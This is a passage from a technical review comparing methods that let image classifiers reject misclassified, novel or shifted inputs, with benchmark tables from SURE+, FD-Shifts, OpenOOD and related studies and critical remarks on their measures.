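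In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a network trained with both CRL and LogitNorm beat ordinary training on both failures, on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. This contradicts their conclusion that training with both aims at once is useless and makes misclassification detection worse than ordinary training. A second experiment with different strengths of LogitNorm did show the loss they describe, and FMFP with LogitNorm lost almost 14 points on CIFAR-100. The two aims conflict in some combinations and settings, but these experiments do not establish that they always do.

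The order of training also matters. Training the network on novelty detection before misclassification detection gave a combined AUROC of 85.6% instead of 87.7%. Using outlier exposure instead of LogitNorm in the second stage raised it to 88.2%, so a method that harms misclassification detection when used alone can still help with the combined problem.

Within RCL, however, the two abilities trade off closely. These are the results of different second stages for the network that started from CRL.

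| Second stage | Misclassification AUROC | Novelty AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 72.0 |
| Average of first and last weights only | 86.5 | 78.9 |
| Penalty and averaging (RCL) | 86.1 | 81.0 |
| Averaging without penalty | 85.7 | 82.7 |
| Penalty without averaging | 85.4 | 82.2 |
| Neither | 84.5 | 84.0 |

Every variant that improves detection of novel images worsens detection of misclassified ones, except the penalty used alone, but the loss is small relative to the gain. Unrestricted tuning raised detection of novel images by 12 points and lowered detection of misclassified ones by 2.4, leaving the latter only 0.3 points below ordinary training.

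On 200 classes of ImageNet, LogitNorm alone beat RCL in the combined test, with an AUROC of 94.1% against 92.6% and an AURC of 233 against 236. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the test having equal numbers of misclassified and novel images. They still prefer RCL because LogitNorm is worse at detecting misclassified images (86.9% against 90.4%). But the published AUROC and AURC values are inconsistent with equal numbers. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 83.5% and a combined AUROC of 91.7%. With equal numbers, the AURC could then not exceed about 150, but the reported value is 243. Novel images were probably far more common than stated, which would favour LogitNorm.

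RCL added little when the classifier was already pre-trained. An image transformer pre-trained on a large ImageNet collection reached a combined AUROC of 92.7% on CIFAR-100 after ordinary fine-tuning, and RCL raised it to 93.1%. This agrees with what Cen and colleagues found about pre-training.

### SURE and SURE+

The results so far date from 2024 or earlier, and most come from small networks trained from scratch. In March 2026, Li and colleagues retested SURE, a 2024 recipe for detecting misclassified inputs, and proposed a successor, SURE+. SURE combines RegMixup, SAM, SWA and CRL with a final layer that compares the direction of the features with one direction per class. SURE+ drops CRL and this special layer. It keeps RegMixup and changes the rest:

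- RegPixMix blends each photo with texture images or altered copies of itself, and the photo keeps its original label.
- F-SAM, a milder version of SAM, minimises a mixture of the loss at the current weights and at the worse point nearby.
- A running average of the weights, in which recent weights count most, replaces SWA. One more pass through the training data then recalculates the averages that the network uses to normalise its features.

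The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with softmax confidence as the only score. The last column is the risk-coverage area for familiar and novel images together, as defined in the section on two thresholds. Each entry in the last two columns has two figures, the first for near novel sets and the second for far ones.

| Training | Accuracy | Misclassification AURC | Novelty AUROC | Combined area |
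|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3 | 61.6 | 80.8 / 79.3 | 202 / 368 |
| RegMixup | 79.4 | 51.7 | 81.1 / 76.7 | 184 / 399 |
| PixMix | 77.2 | 60.0 | 79.9 / 81.0 | 210 / 374 |
| SURE | 80.6 | 44.6 | 79.2 / 74.2 | 199 / 393 |
| SURE without CRL and the special layer | 80.7 | 43.7 | 80.5 / 77.4 | 187 / 352 |
| SURE+ without RegPixMix | 80.8 | 43.3 | 81.1 / 77.2 | 182 / 368 |
| SURE+ | 81.7 | 39.4 | 82.1 / 83.0 | 173 / 314 |

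SURE repeats the earlier pattern, improving misclassification detection and accuracy but detecting novel inputs less well than ordinary training. Its combined area on far sets is also larger, and therefore worse. SURE+ improves on ordinary training in every column. It makes fewer errors, but that explains only part of the improvement. A perfect ranking would have an AURC of 28 at the accuracy of ordinary training and 18 at that of SURE+, so the excess over a perfect ranking fell from 34 to 21.

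Li and colleagues state that every component contributes, but their step-by-step results are mixed. Replacing SWA with the running average raised the combined area on far sets from 352 to 420. Recalculating the normalisation brought it back to 356, and F-SAM raised it again to 368. Most of the improvement on far sets came from RegPixMix, which trains with texture images. One of the four far sets consists of textures, so some of that gain may come from the resemblance. Results for each set would show how much.

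On ImageNet, with a large pretrained transformer (DINOv3 ViT-L/16), the old SURE recipe improved detection of both misclassified and novel inputs, without the earlier trade-off between them. It lowered the misclassification AURC from 28.3 to 24.3 and raised the novelty AUROC from 81.7% to 82.7% on near sets and from 90.6% to 91.5% on far ones. SURE+ improved all three figures further, to 22.5, 83.1% and 92.6%.

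SURE+ is not always the best choice when a second score is used. On the near ImageNet sets, PixMix with the Mahalanobis score had the lowest combined area, 140, while the best result for SURE+ was 145, with ReAct. Each ImageNet result comes from a single training run, so small differences between recipes may be due to chance.

### Whether the trade-off is inherent

A designer could train one network normally to provide the label and the softmax confidence, and a separate network with outlier exposure to provide only a novelty signal. Training the second network could not make the first worse at ranking its own errors, so the task does not force a choice between detecting errors and detecting novel inputs. Any conflict must come from using one network, and usually one score, for both.

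In these experiments, much of that conflict came from the training objective. Changing only the label of the blended outliers removed the harm to misclassification detection, and FMFP and SURE+ improved detection of both misclassified and novel inputs without an objective for novel inputs. The tuning results for RCL suggest that some trade-off remains once the network and method are fixed. The theory gives reason to expect this when softmax confidence is the only score.

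A second score can partly solve this problem. Adding a nearest-neighbour score to softmax confidence lowered the combined area for SURE+ from 314 to 253 on the far CIFAR-100 sets but left it at 173 on the near sets. Li and colleagues suggest using two scores with outlier exposure and OpenMix as well, but did not test this. Testing it could show how much of the damage from outlier exposure is in the features and how much is only in the softmax confidence.

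## Benchmarks across many kinds of shift

Most of the results so far come from papers that propose a method, and the researchers who proposed the method also chose the datasets and tuned the competing methods. A benchmark runs many methods under the same rules on many kinds of input. It can show whether an advantage on one dataset carries over to others, and where a method makes results worse. It usually can't show why a method does better, because the methods differ in several respects.

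### A pooled test of both failures

Kim and colleagues built two benchmarks for the combined problem. The smaller one uses CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups such as flowers, fish and trees. Two classes from each group are the familiar data, and the other three are the near novel data. For example, a network might be trained on roses and tulips and then tested on orchids. The far novel data are house numbers, scenes, textures and random noise.

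The larger benchmark has 200 familiar ImageNet classes. Its near set contains 200 other ImageNet classes that are close to the familiar ones in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree. Its far sets contain food, objects and places.

The LSUN scenes had to be properly resized first, because careless resizing in the widely used version left artefacts that a simple measure of smoothness can detect. The Mahalanobis score had a published AUROC of 98.2% on that version, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. On properly resized scenes, with the 40 familiar classes, its AUROC was 51.8%, and Kim and colleagues left it out of the comparison. The familiar data also changed, so the artefacts may not explain the whole drop.

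They compared ten methods against softmax confidence. The table gives some of the results on the CIFAR benchmark. The columns for novel sets contain AUROCs in per cent, and AURCs are multiplied by 1,000 here and in the rest of this section. ODIN rescales the logits and slightly alters the input, and OpenMax re-estimates the class probabilities to allow for an unknown class.

| Method | Accuracy | Misclassification AURC | Near classes | House numbers | Textures | Noise | Combined AURC |
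|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 74.4 | 75 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 70.7 | 72.1 | 773 |
| Correctness ranking loss | 75.2 | 69 | 73.0 | 78.4 | 71.9 | 69.1 | 770 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 79.5 | 47 | 75.5 | 81.4 | 77.5 | 95.0 | 732 |
| ODIN | 74.4 | 89 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 70.6 | 79.8 | 802 |
| OpenMax | 74.0 | 163 | 64.2 | 79.9 | 79.3 | 83.0 | 769 |
| Outlier exposure | 72.9 | 94 | 71.1 | 96.1 | 97.7 | 80.9 | 740 |

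The ensemble had the best combined AURC on both benchmarks. On ImageNet it scored 570, against 576 for outlier exposure and 586 for softmax confidence. Kim and colleagues conclude that every method works well on only some kinds of unknown. Outlier exposure, for instance, does very well on textures and house numbers but worse than softmax confidence on near classes and on the classifier's own mistakes. No method raised the AUROC for near classes by more than about three points.

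The ensemble's lead comes largely from its accuracy, as Kim and colleagues also point out. If the combined AURC pools all the test images, a perfect ranking on the CIFAR benchmark would score about 683 at the ensemble's accuracy and 701 at outlier exposure's. The ensemble scored 49 above its best possible score, and outlier exposure scored 38 above its own. By this measure, outlier exposure ranked its predictions better, and the ensemble won because more of its predictions were correct.

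The result also depends on the mix of test images. About 88% of the test images in the CIFAR benchmark are novel, and a third of those are random noise. On the noise images, the AUROC of softmax confidence had a standard deviation of 14 points over five training runs, while the ensemble's 95% comes from a single ensemble. The result could have been closer with fewer noise images.

On ImageNet, outlier exposure instead raised accuracy from 81.1% to 83.2% and lowered the misclassification AURC from 42 to 34, which is further evidence that the trade-off between the two failures is not fixed. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of outliers, but the network, image resolution and number of training images also changed.

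They also found that near novel images are harder to reject than misclassified ones. With softmax confidence on ImageNet, the AURC was 283 for near images and 42 for misclassified ones. Much of this gap comes from the larger number of failures in the near test, where even a perfect ranking would score about 192, compared with 19 in the misclassification test. The excess over a perfect ranking is still about four times as large for near images.

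### Three requirements for a fair comparison

The FD-Shifts benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues covers more kinds of shift. It starts from three faults in earlier tests, each of which leads to a requirement:

1. Separate research fields used measures that excluded each other's methods or ignored changes to the classifier. A benchmark needs one measure that works for any confidence score and counts the score's effect on accuracy.
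2. Papers on misclassification tested almost only familiar inputs, and papers on novelty tested only new classes. A benchmark needs a realistic range of failure sources, including shifted inputs.
3. Papers on novelty tested against an outlier label. A benchmark should use the classifier's actual failures.

ConfidNet illustrates the first fault. It trains an additional network to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. On familiar CIFAR-100 images, its AUROC for separating misclassified from correct predictions was 88.9%, compared with 87.5% for softmax confidence averaged over dropout samples. But the classifier was more accurate with averaging, at 75.5% against 73.3% with ConfidNet. AURC, for which lower is better, reflects both effects and was 67.0 with averaging and 72.7 with ConfidNet. Jaeger and colleagues therefore chose AURC as their main measure, before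 the objections that led to AUGRC.

### From familiar photos to new classes

FD-Shifts trains classifiers on house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, wildlife photos (iWildCam), medical images (CAMELYON) and BREEDS, a version of ImageNet with broad classes. The tests range from familiar images to new classes:

- Corrupted images have one of 15 kinds of damage, such as noise or blur, at five strengths.
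- Images with unseen sub-classes show a variety of a known class that training left out, such as a new breed of dog. Jaeger and colleagues also put medical images from other clinics in this group.
- Near new classes are either held-back classes of the training dataset or, for the two CIFAR datasets, the classes of the other one.
- Far new classes come from a different kind of dataset, such as house numbers for a network trained on animals and vehicles.

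The scores include softmax confidence, entropy and the largest logit, each with and without dropout at test time, together with ConfidNet, DeepGamblers and DeVries and Taylor's learned confidence output. Jaeger and colleagues ran most of them on both a convolutional network trained from scratch and ViT-B/16, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They tested the Mahalanobis score only on the transformer. The table gives AURCs, mostly averages over five training runs.

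| Familiar data | Test | CNN: softmax | CNN: softmax, dropout | CNN: largest logit | ViT: softmax | ViT: largest logit | ViT: Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | familiar | 70.2 | 67.0 | 87.6 | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | corrupted | 289 | 269 | 312 | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| BREEDS | unseen sub-classes | 175 | 173 | 188 | 105 | 120 | 159 |
| CAMELYON | other clinics | 143 | 151 | 143 | 62.5 | 61.0 | 95.1 |
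| iWildCam | held-back classes (near) | 217 | 180 | 240 | 267 | 271 | 360 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 312 | 311 | 318 | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet (far) | 321 | 318 | 270 | 255 | 253 | 222 |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers (far) | 429 | 438 | 421 | 404 | 401 | 410 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 (far) | 55.1 | 54.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 51.2 | 48.8 |

On familiar and shifted images, softmax confidence was usually the best score or close to it. In eight of the convolutional network's twelve tests on such images, softmax confidence averaged over dropout worked best, either on an ordinary network or on one trained with the DeepGamblers loss. The medical images were the main exception. On familiar medical images, the "abstain" output of DeepGamblers had an AURC of 4.1, compared with 6.9 for the ordinary network with dropout. Results on that dataset varied so much between runs that Jaeger and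 colleagues used ten runs instead of five.

On far new classes, the largest logit (with or without dropout) or the Mahalanobis score had the lowest AURC in 12 of 14 comparisons. The gains can look smaller than they are because even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero. For a CIFAR-10 network tested with house numbers, the largest logit lowers the AURC only from 429 to 421, but a perfect ranking would score about 409, so the largest logit removes about two fifths of the avoidable AURC.

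Jaeger and colleagues write that novelty scores already lose their advantage on new classes that are close to the familiar ones, except for the Mahalanobis score on SVHN. But in their results for the transformer, the Mahalanobis score was the best in three of the four near tests, those with SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, and the worst by a wide margin in the fourth, with wildlife photos. The benchmark supports the weaker claim that novelty scores are unreliable on near classes.

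In one of the far results, some of the largest logit's advantage may also come from resizing artefacts. FD-Shifts uses a resized version of TinyImageNet from an earlier project, and Kim and colleagues reported resizing artefacts in TinyImageNet like those in LSUN. On the convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, the largest logit had a clear advantage over softmax confidence with TinyImageNet but none with house numbers, where its AURC was 544 against 533 for softmax confidence.

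The transformer had lower AURCs than the convolutional network on every dataset except the wildlife photos. It did not rank its predictions better overall, so the improvement came from its higher accuracy. The two classifiers differ in architecture, pretraining and image size, and the benchmark does not separate their effects.

### Leaving out misclassified inputs

FD-Shifts leaves misclassified familiar images out of its tests of new classes, so accepting them doesn't affect the score. The classifier's accuracy still affects the AURC, because when more mistakes are removed, novel images make up a larger share of the images that remain.

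The removal changes the results considerably. For the transformer on the wildlife photos with held-back classes, the largest logit averaged over dropout ranked first of nine scores by AUROC under the usual protocol but fell to eighth after the removal. Entropy rose from seventh to first. These reversals support the objection to counting misclassified images as cases to accept.

However, leaving them out only partly solves the problem for a system with one rejection rule, because the designer needs to know how a score handles the mixture. The designer can estimate this from the published AUROCs. For the transformer trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the novel data, they are as follows.

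| Score | Misclassified against correct | Novel against correct | Combined, equal numbers of both failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 90.3 | 91.9 | 91.1 |
| Largest logit | 84.5 | 94.3 | 89.4 |

The largest logit has a better combined AUROC than softmax confidence only when more than about 71% of failures are novel images. At this network's accuracy of 91.6%, that requires more than about 17% of all inputs to be novel. A designer who looked only at the new-class test would choose the largest logit, even for a system that rarely receives new classes and would do better with softmax confidence.

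The separate tests are still useful because they show which kind of failure a score misses. Combining them would require adding the misclassified images back as failures and stating the share of novel inputs.

### Confidence rounded to one

FD-Shifts also found a numerical problem that puts softmax confidence at a disadvantage. In the usual 32-bit format, computers round probabilities extremely close to 1 to exactly 1. With two competing classes, this happens once the gap between their logits exceeds about 17. Two dog images with gaps of 18 and 25 would both have a confidence of 1, so the score could not rank one above the other.

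Transformers are confident enough for this to happen often. The table compares 32-bit and 64-bit calculations on familiar images, using the AUROC for separating misclassified from correct predictions.

| Classifier and data | Rounded to one, 32-bit | AUROC, 32-bit | AUROC, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 85.9 | 94.9 |
| ViT, BREEDS | 52.6% | 88.9 | 94.4 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 30.3% | 90.1 | 90.3 |
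| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 93.7 | 93.7 |

Storing the logits in a 16-bit format, as Jaeger and colleagues first did to save disk space, lowered the AUROC to 69.3%. The loss of nine points on CIFAR-10 is larger than most of the gains papers report for new scores.

Rounding can also change which score performs best. On familiar CIFAR-10 images, the transformer's softmax confidence had an AURC of 0.95 in 64-bit precision and 3.48 in 32-bit precision. The largest logit, which doesn't pass through the softmax function, had an AURC of 1.27, so it would have looked much better than softmax confidence in a 32-bit comparison. Older results that favour novelty scores on transformers may therefore understate how well softmax confidence performs.

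Jaeger and colleagues recommend either converting the logits to 64 bits or dividing them by a constant before computing the softmax. They also corrected the calculation of AURC for tied scores. One earlier program ordered tied inputs arbitrarily, and another treated the risk as zero beyond the highest threshold, which favoured methods with many inputs tied at the highest score.

### Whether softmax confidence still leads

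Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, used the FD-Shifts protocol to compare 22 scores, including many newer ones. They tested a convolutional network (VGG-13) with three training methods and a fine-tuned transformer, on four datasets. They grouped the novel datasets as near, middle or far according to their distance from the familiar data, measured with CLIP, a network that relates images to text.

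For each setting, they identified the scores that a statistical test could not distinguish from the best one. The table lists the scores that appeared most often in these top groups.

| Test | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified images | GEN, softmax confidence, learned confidence | GEN, softmax confidence |
| Near novel images | Energy, largest logit | no consistent winner |
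| Middle novel images | CTM, fDBD, Energy | reconstruction error |
| Far novel images | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | residual, ViM |

GEN is a generalised entropy of the softmax probabilities. CTM compares the direction of an input's features with each class's average, fDBD uses the distance to the boundary between classes, and NNGuide uses nearest neighbours. The reconstruction error measures how poorly the main directions of the training features reproduce a new input's features.

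Softmax-based scores thus still lead on misclassified images, but other scores lead on novel ones. The statistical test does not correct for the number of comparisons, and a correction would enlarge the top groups, so being in a top group is better evidence than being left out of one. The novel data also include the resized version of LSUN, so artefacts may have affected some rankings.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to explain why different scores perform best on different networks. They measured neural collapse, the tendency of a trained network to draw the features of each class together and align them with the weights of the final layer. Networks with similar measurements tended to have similar rankings of scores, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.70. CTM and fDBD did better on more collapsed networks, while scores based on reconstruction did better on less collapsed ones. These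 results are correlations, and no experiment has yet controlled the degree of collapse during training.

They then used the measurements to predict a shortlist of scores for a new network without using any novel data. The method, trained on VGG-13 networks and applied to ResNet-18 networks, selected about eight of the 22 scores. Compared with always using CTM, the strongest fixed choice, using the best score on the shortlist cut the average AUGRC gap to the best of all 22 by 55% for near images, 75% for middle ones and 80% for far ones.

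This overstates the practical benefit, because a designer without novel data does not know which of the eight scores is best. A longer list is also more likely to contain a good score. For near images, the gap was 2.08 for CTM, 1.46 for a random list of the same length and 0.93 for the predicted list, so the random list achieved more than half of the predicted list's improvement over CTM. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, random lists did about as well as predicted ones.

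The ranking also depends on the scale of the data. Mahalanobis++, a version of the Mahalanobis score that first scales all feature vectors to the same length, rarely reached a top group on the four smaller datasets. On ImageNet, it was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other score.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier summarise a 2026 study by Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, which also found that no single score was best at detecting novel inputs for every network. The study compared at least 21 scores on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. Average detection improved with accuracy up to the standard recipe, then declined slightly for recipes that raised accuracy further through strong regularisation, such as blending images.

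Kalita and Singh conclude from earlier evaluations that elaborate scores rarely beat softmax confidence and similar baselines at detecting misclassified inputs. A good supplement can still improve slightly on softmax confidence, as Shin and Kim found for CANARY on shifted images.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier follow FD-Shifts in comparing novel images only with correctly classified ones, so their rankings do not show which score is best for rejecting both misclassified and novel inputs. Li and colleagues come closer to measuring this because their two-threshold tests pool both kinds of failure, but they chose the thresholds using the test data.

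## Shifted inputs that the classifier still gets right: reject or accept

Suppose the pet classifier receives 1,000 blurred photos of dogs, cats and rabbits and labels 700 of them correctly. Rejecting them all discards 700 correct labels, while accepting them all lets 300 errors through. If a rejection is 0.4 times as bad as a wrong label, rejecting all the photos is as bad as 400 errors, so accepting them is better. If a rejection is only 0.2 times as bad, rejecting them all is as bad as 200 errors, so rejecting is better.

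A confidence score that partly separates right answers from wrong ones can beat both policies. If it accepts 650 of the right answers and 100 of the wrong ones, the loss is 200 at the higher rejection cost and 150 at the lower one. But researchers disagree about whether a good score should separate these photos, and they design their tests accordingly.

### Accept known classes or accept correct labels

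Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) want the detector to accept all 1,000 photos. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, they argue that machine learning aims to generalise beyond the training data, so a detector should not treat a change in appearance as a sign of novelty. In one of their benchmarks, a system learns to recognise COVID-19 from a single source of chest X-rays. It should accept chest X-rays from two other sources, but reject bone X-rays and CT scans.

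Their score, SEM, is meant to ignore appearance. It divides the density of an image's top-layer features, which reflect both content and style, by the density of simple first-layer statistics, which mostly reflect style. If content and style are independent, the style cancels out, so blurring an image of a dog should not lower its score. However, SEM does not use the predicted label, so it cannot directly identify the 300 errors.

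Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, define the inputs to accept as those the deployed classifier labels correctly. The system should accept the 700 inputs it labels correctly and reject the 300 it labels wrongly, along with all novel inputs. In their view, accepting every shifted input assumes the classifier labels them all correctly, and rejecting every one assumes it labels none correctly. Real classifiers label some of them correctly, so the right decision for the same blurred photo can differ between networks.

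In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) study runtime monitors, which discard unsafe predictions while a system is in use. They also aim to detect inputs that the model gets wrong, which they call "out-of-model-scope". Like Jaeger and colleagues, they regard novelty detection as only a proxy for finding these inputs.

They illustrate the problem with a ResNet-34 that labels 93.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its accuracy falls gradually as they brighten the images, so no brightness level marks a natural boundary of the training distribution. The table shows how well a perfect detector of brightening would detect the classifier's errors, calculated from their accuracies with equal numbers of original and brightened images.

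| Brightness factor | Accuracy on brightened images | Share of all errors rejected | Share of rejected labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 76% | 20% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 91% | 62% |

At a factor of 2, four out of five rejections discard a right answer, while a quarter of the errors still get through.

Guérin and colleagues then simulated perfect novelty detectors in 54 scenarios. They combined three familiar datasets with novel classes, altered images and adversarial attacks, using two networks for each dataset. Even in the scenarios with novel classes, the median share of errors rejected was below 93%, because the detector accepts every misclassified familiar image. The share it misses grows as novel inputs become rarer. If the classifier is 93.7% accurate, a perfect novelty detector misses about 6% of the errors when half the inputs are novel and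 36% when a tenth are.

They also compared six real monitors and found that a monitor's rank at novelty detection did not reliably predict its rank at error detection. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, accepts an input if its features fall inside boxes drawn around the training features. Drawing the boxes around only the correctly classified training images raised the average share of errors rejected from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

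*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose monitor thresholds, adopts the same error-based target. Guérin and colleagues call this target unambiguous, but they also ask whether an extremely bright picture of a dog should keep the label "dog". We can't tell whether the classifier made an error on such a picture unless we can decide what its correct label is.

### The case for rejecting right answers

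A more cautious designer might reject a blurred photo even if the classifier labels it correctly, because the answer may have been luck. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes such a rule for aircraft, under which the system should discard a prediction, however confident, when the internal features that normally support it are absent. The paper also calls such inputs out of the model's scope, but it judges them by the basis for the prediction, whereas Guérin and colleagues consider only whether the prediction is correct.

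*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a model's scope as the inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate, so an input can be out of scope even if the model happens to label it correctly. Suppose a classifier correctly labels only 10% of very blurred photos of a certain kind. The error-based target counts that 10% as cases to accept. But if nothing in the photos distinguishes them from the rest, no score can pick them out, and in a large test the best policy is still to reject the whole group. The fact that some correct answers are lucky is therefore a weak objection to the error-based target.

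The lack of evidence about untested shifts is a stronger reason to reject. A designer may know that the classifier labels 70% of blurred test photos correctly and still not know how accurate it is on photos taken through a cracked lens. A threshold validated on sharp photos is not guaranteed to work for either group. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) similarly argues that developers can measure how often a detector raises false alarms within a system's intended scope, but cannot give an absolute detection rate without representative data from outside it.

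The same paper suggests adding checks whose effect developers can estimate. In its example, a component is meant for vehicles in Germany, and half of all uses outside its scope occur abroad. A location check that catches 99% of those catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses. The check also rejects foreign road scenes that the component would have handled correctly, but the designer accepts this loss to get a figure that can be used in a safety argument.

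### Detectors when shifted images count as familiar

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested how well detectors perform when they have to accept shifted images of known classes. They set this requirement because a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurred dog unknown, and because rejecting the image wastes any ability the classifier has to recognise the dog.

The standard test compares ImageNet photos with novel images. The full-spectrum version also expects the detector to accept corrupted images, pictures in other styles such as paintings, and newly collected photos. With a ResNet-50, most detectors lost more than 10 points of AUROC against near novel images. The AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, which arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy, lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%.

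These losses are hard to interpret because the classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76.2% on the standard images to 54.4% on the full set. Given the usual sizes of the datasets, this implies an accuracy of about 35% on the shifted images. Softmax confidence separated the shifted images from near novel ones with an AUROC of about 47%, slightly worse than chance. This is a bad failure if the detector should accept every known class, but if it should reject errors, low scores are appropriate for the roughly two thirds of shifted images that the classifier gets wrong.

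The remaining third is the main problem for such a system. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compared the scores of correctly classified shifted images and novel images. All seven detectors it tested confused the two groups, and a threshold strict enough to reject many novel images also rejected many correctly classified ones.

Training can reduce the conflict. AugMix, which trains a network on blends of altered copies of each photo, raised accuracy on the full set to 57.5%. SHE, a score that compares an input's features with a stored pattern for each class, reached an AUROC of 61.2% against near-novel images with ordinary training and 69.7% with AugMix, the best result in the full-spectrum test.

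### Averly and Chao's comparison

Averly and Chao first tested the two extreme policies. They set a softmax confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ImageNet images and applied it to four shifted sets. CLIP networks are known for handling changes in style well. Each cell gives the percentage of shifted images classified correctly, followed by the percentage the threshold accepted.

| Shifted images | ResNet-50 | CLIP, ResNet-50 | CLIP, ViT-L/14 |
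|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photos (ImageNet-V2) | 72.4 / 93.9 | 59.5 / 95.4 | 75.8 / 94.6 |
| Sketches (ImageNet-S) | 24.1 / 65.7 | 35.5 / 78.4 | 59.6 / 87.4 |
| Various styles (ImageNet-R) | 36.2 / 71.6 | 60.6 / 92.3 | 87.7 / 96.1 |
| Photos selected for causing errors (ImageNet-A) | 0.0 / 81.5 | 22.8 / 89.5 | 70.7 / 91.2 |

On the last three sets, the CLIP networks accepted more of the shifted images than the ordinary ResNet-50 did. This is worse if the goal is to detect shift, but they also labelled more of the images correctly. The threshold still accepted too many errors. The ordinary ResNet-50 accepted 65.7% of the sketches but correctly labelled only 24.1% of all the sketches, so at least 63% of the labels it accepted were wrong.

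The main comparison tested five scores on several networks, using a stricter threshold that accepted 95% of correctly classified familiar images. Softmax confidence was best at rejecting misclassified familiar images on every network, and generally best at separating correct from incorrect predictions on shifted images. This agrees with the FD-Shifts results on corrupted images and unseen sub-classes. No score was consistently best on novel images. The hardest task was to accept correctly classified shifted images while rejecting misclassified familiar ones, because the two groups' scores overlap.

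Averly and Chao also report that networks with higher accuracy on shifted images make it easier to tell right labels from wrong ones. Their use of F1 for shifted images weakens this conclusion, because F1 rises with accuracy even for a system that accepts everything and so cannot separate the labels. Such a system has an F1 of 2a/(1 + a), where a is the accuracy, which gives 53% at an accuracy of 36.2% and 93% at 87.7%. The evidence is better for familiar images, where they measured the share of wrong labels accepted. That share generally fell as accuracy rose, though one ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe was an exception.

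### A ratio of correct to wrong predictions

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive a score for the error-based target from the Neyman–Pearson result, which also makes the density ratio g(x) optimal for novelty detection. They apply it to a different pair of distributions. Let p_c(x) be the density of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and p_w(x) the density of those it labels wrongly, whatever the cause. The system accepts x when

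p_c(x) / p_w(x) ≥ t.

Among all rules that reject the same share of correct predictions, this one accepts the fewest wrong ones.

For example, suppose drawings of dogs make up 3% of the correct predictions in use and 1% of the wrong ones, while dogs seen from behind make up 1% of the correct predictions and 4% of the wrong ones. The ratios of the correct share to the wrong share are 3 and 0.25, so the test rejects dogs seen from behind first. If the designer counted drawings as novel, a test based on g(x) would probably reject the drawings first, because the training photos include dogs seen from behind but no drawings.

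The new ratio still depends on g(x) when some inputs belong to unseen classes. Thresholding it is equivalent to thresholding a weighted sum of r(x) and g(x), as in the theory section, with both failures treated as equally bad. Here r(x) covers both familiar and shifted inputs from known classes. The ratio also changes with the mix of familiar, shifted and novel inputs.

Softmax confidence is optimal in this sense if it equals the true chance that the label is right. The margin, the gap between the two largest logits, is then nearly optimal too, provided that two classes share almost all of the probability. Heng and Soh add scores that estimate the ratio from features:

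1. Run the classifier on labelled training images and separate those it gets right from those it gets wrong.
2. Measure how far a new input's features are from each group. Δ-MDS uses the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre, and Δ-KNN uses distances to the nearest neighbours.
3. Give a high score to an input that is close to the correct group and far from the wrong one.
4. Optionally, add a weighted margin.

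The theory requires p_c and p_w for the inputs the classifier receives in use, but these scores estimate them from training images. Blur may cause errors that don't resemble the misclassified training examples, so experiments are needed to determine how well the method works under shift.

The next table gives some of the results as AURC × 1000, where lower is better. EVA is a large pretrained transformer, and the ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet. The shifted tests mix ordinary ImageNet photos with sketches or corrupted images.

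| Score | EVA: familiar | EVA: sketches | EVA: corrupted | ResNet-50: familiar | ResNet-50: sketches | ResNet-50: corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 33.2 | 81.5 | 64.1 | 96.7 | 234 | 226 |
| Margin | 23.3 | 59.0 | 55.0 | 86.1 | 245 | 224 |
| SIRC, feature norm | 36.8 | 87.1 | 68.4 | 189 | 462 | 405 |
| Mahalanobis | 40.1 | 72.6 | 68.0 | 212 | 584 | 583 |
| Δ-MDS | 25.6 | 57.6 | 55.0 | 130 | 303 | 273 |
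| Δ-MDS with margin | 22.6 | 54.5 | 51.2 | 83.3 | 241 | 219 |

Comparing distances to correct and wrong examples clearly improved on the ordinary Mahalanobis score. But on EVA, the margin alone gave 84% of the combined score's average gain over softmax confidence. Rescaling the logits can change how softmax confidence ranks inputs, but not how the margin ranks them. Heng and Soh did not tune the scale, so part of the margin's lead may be due to a weak softmax baseline.

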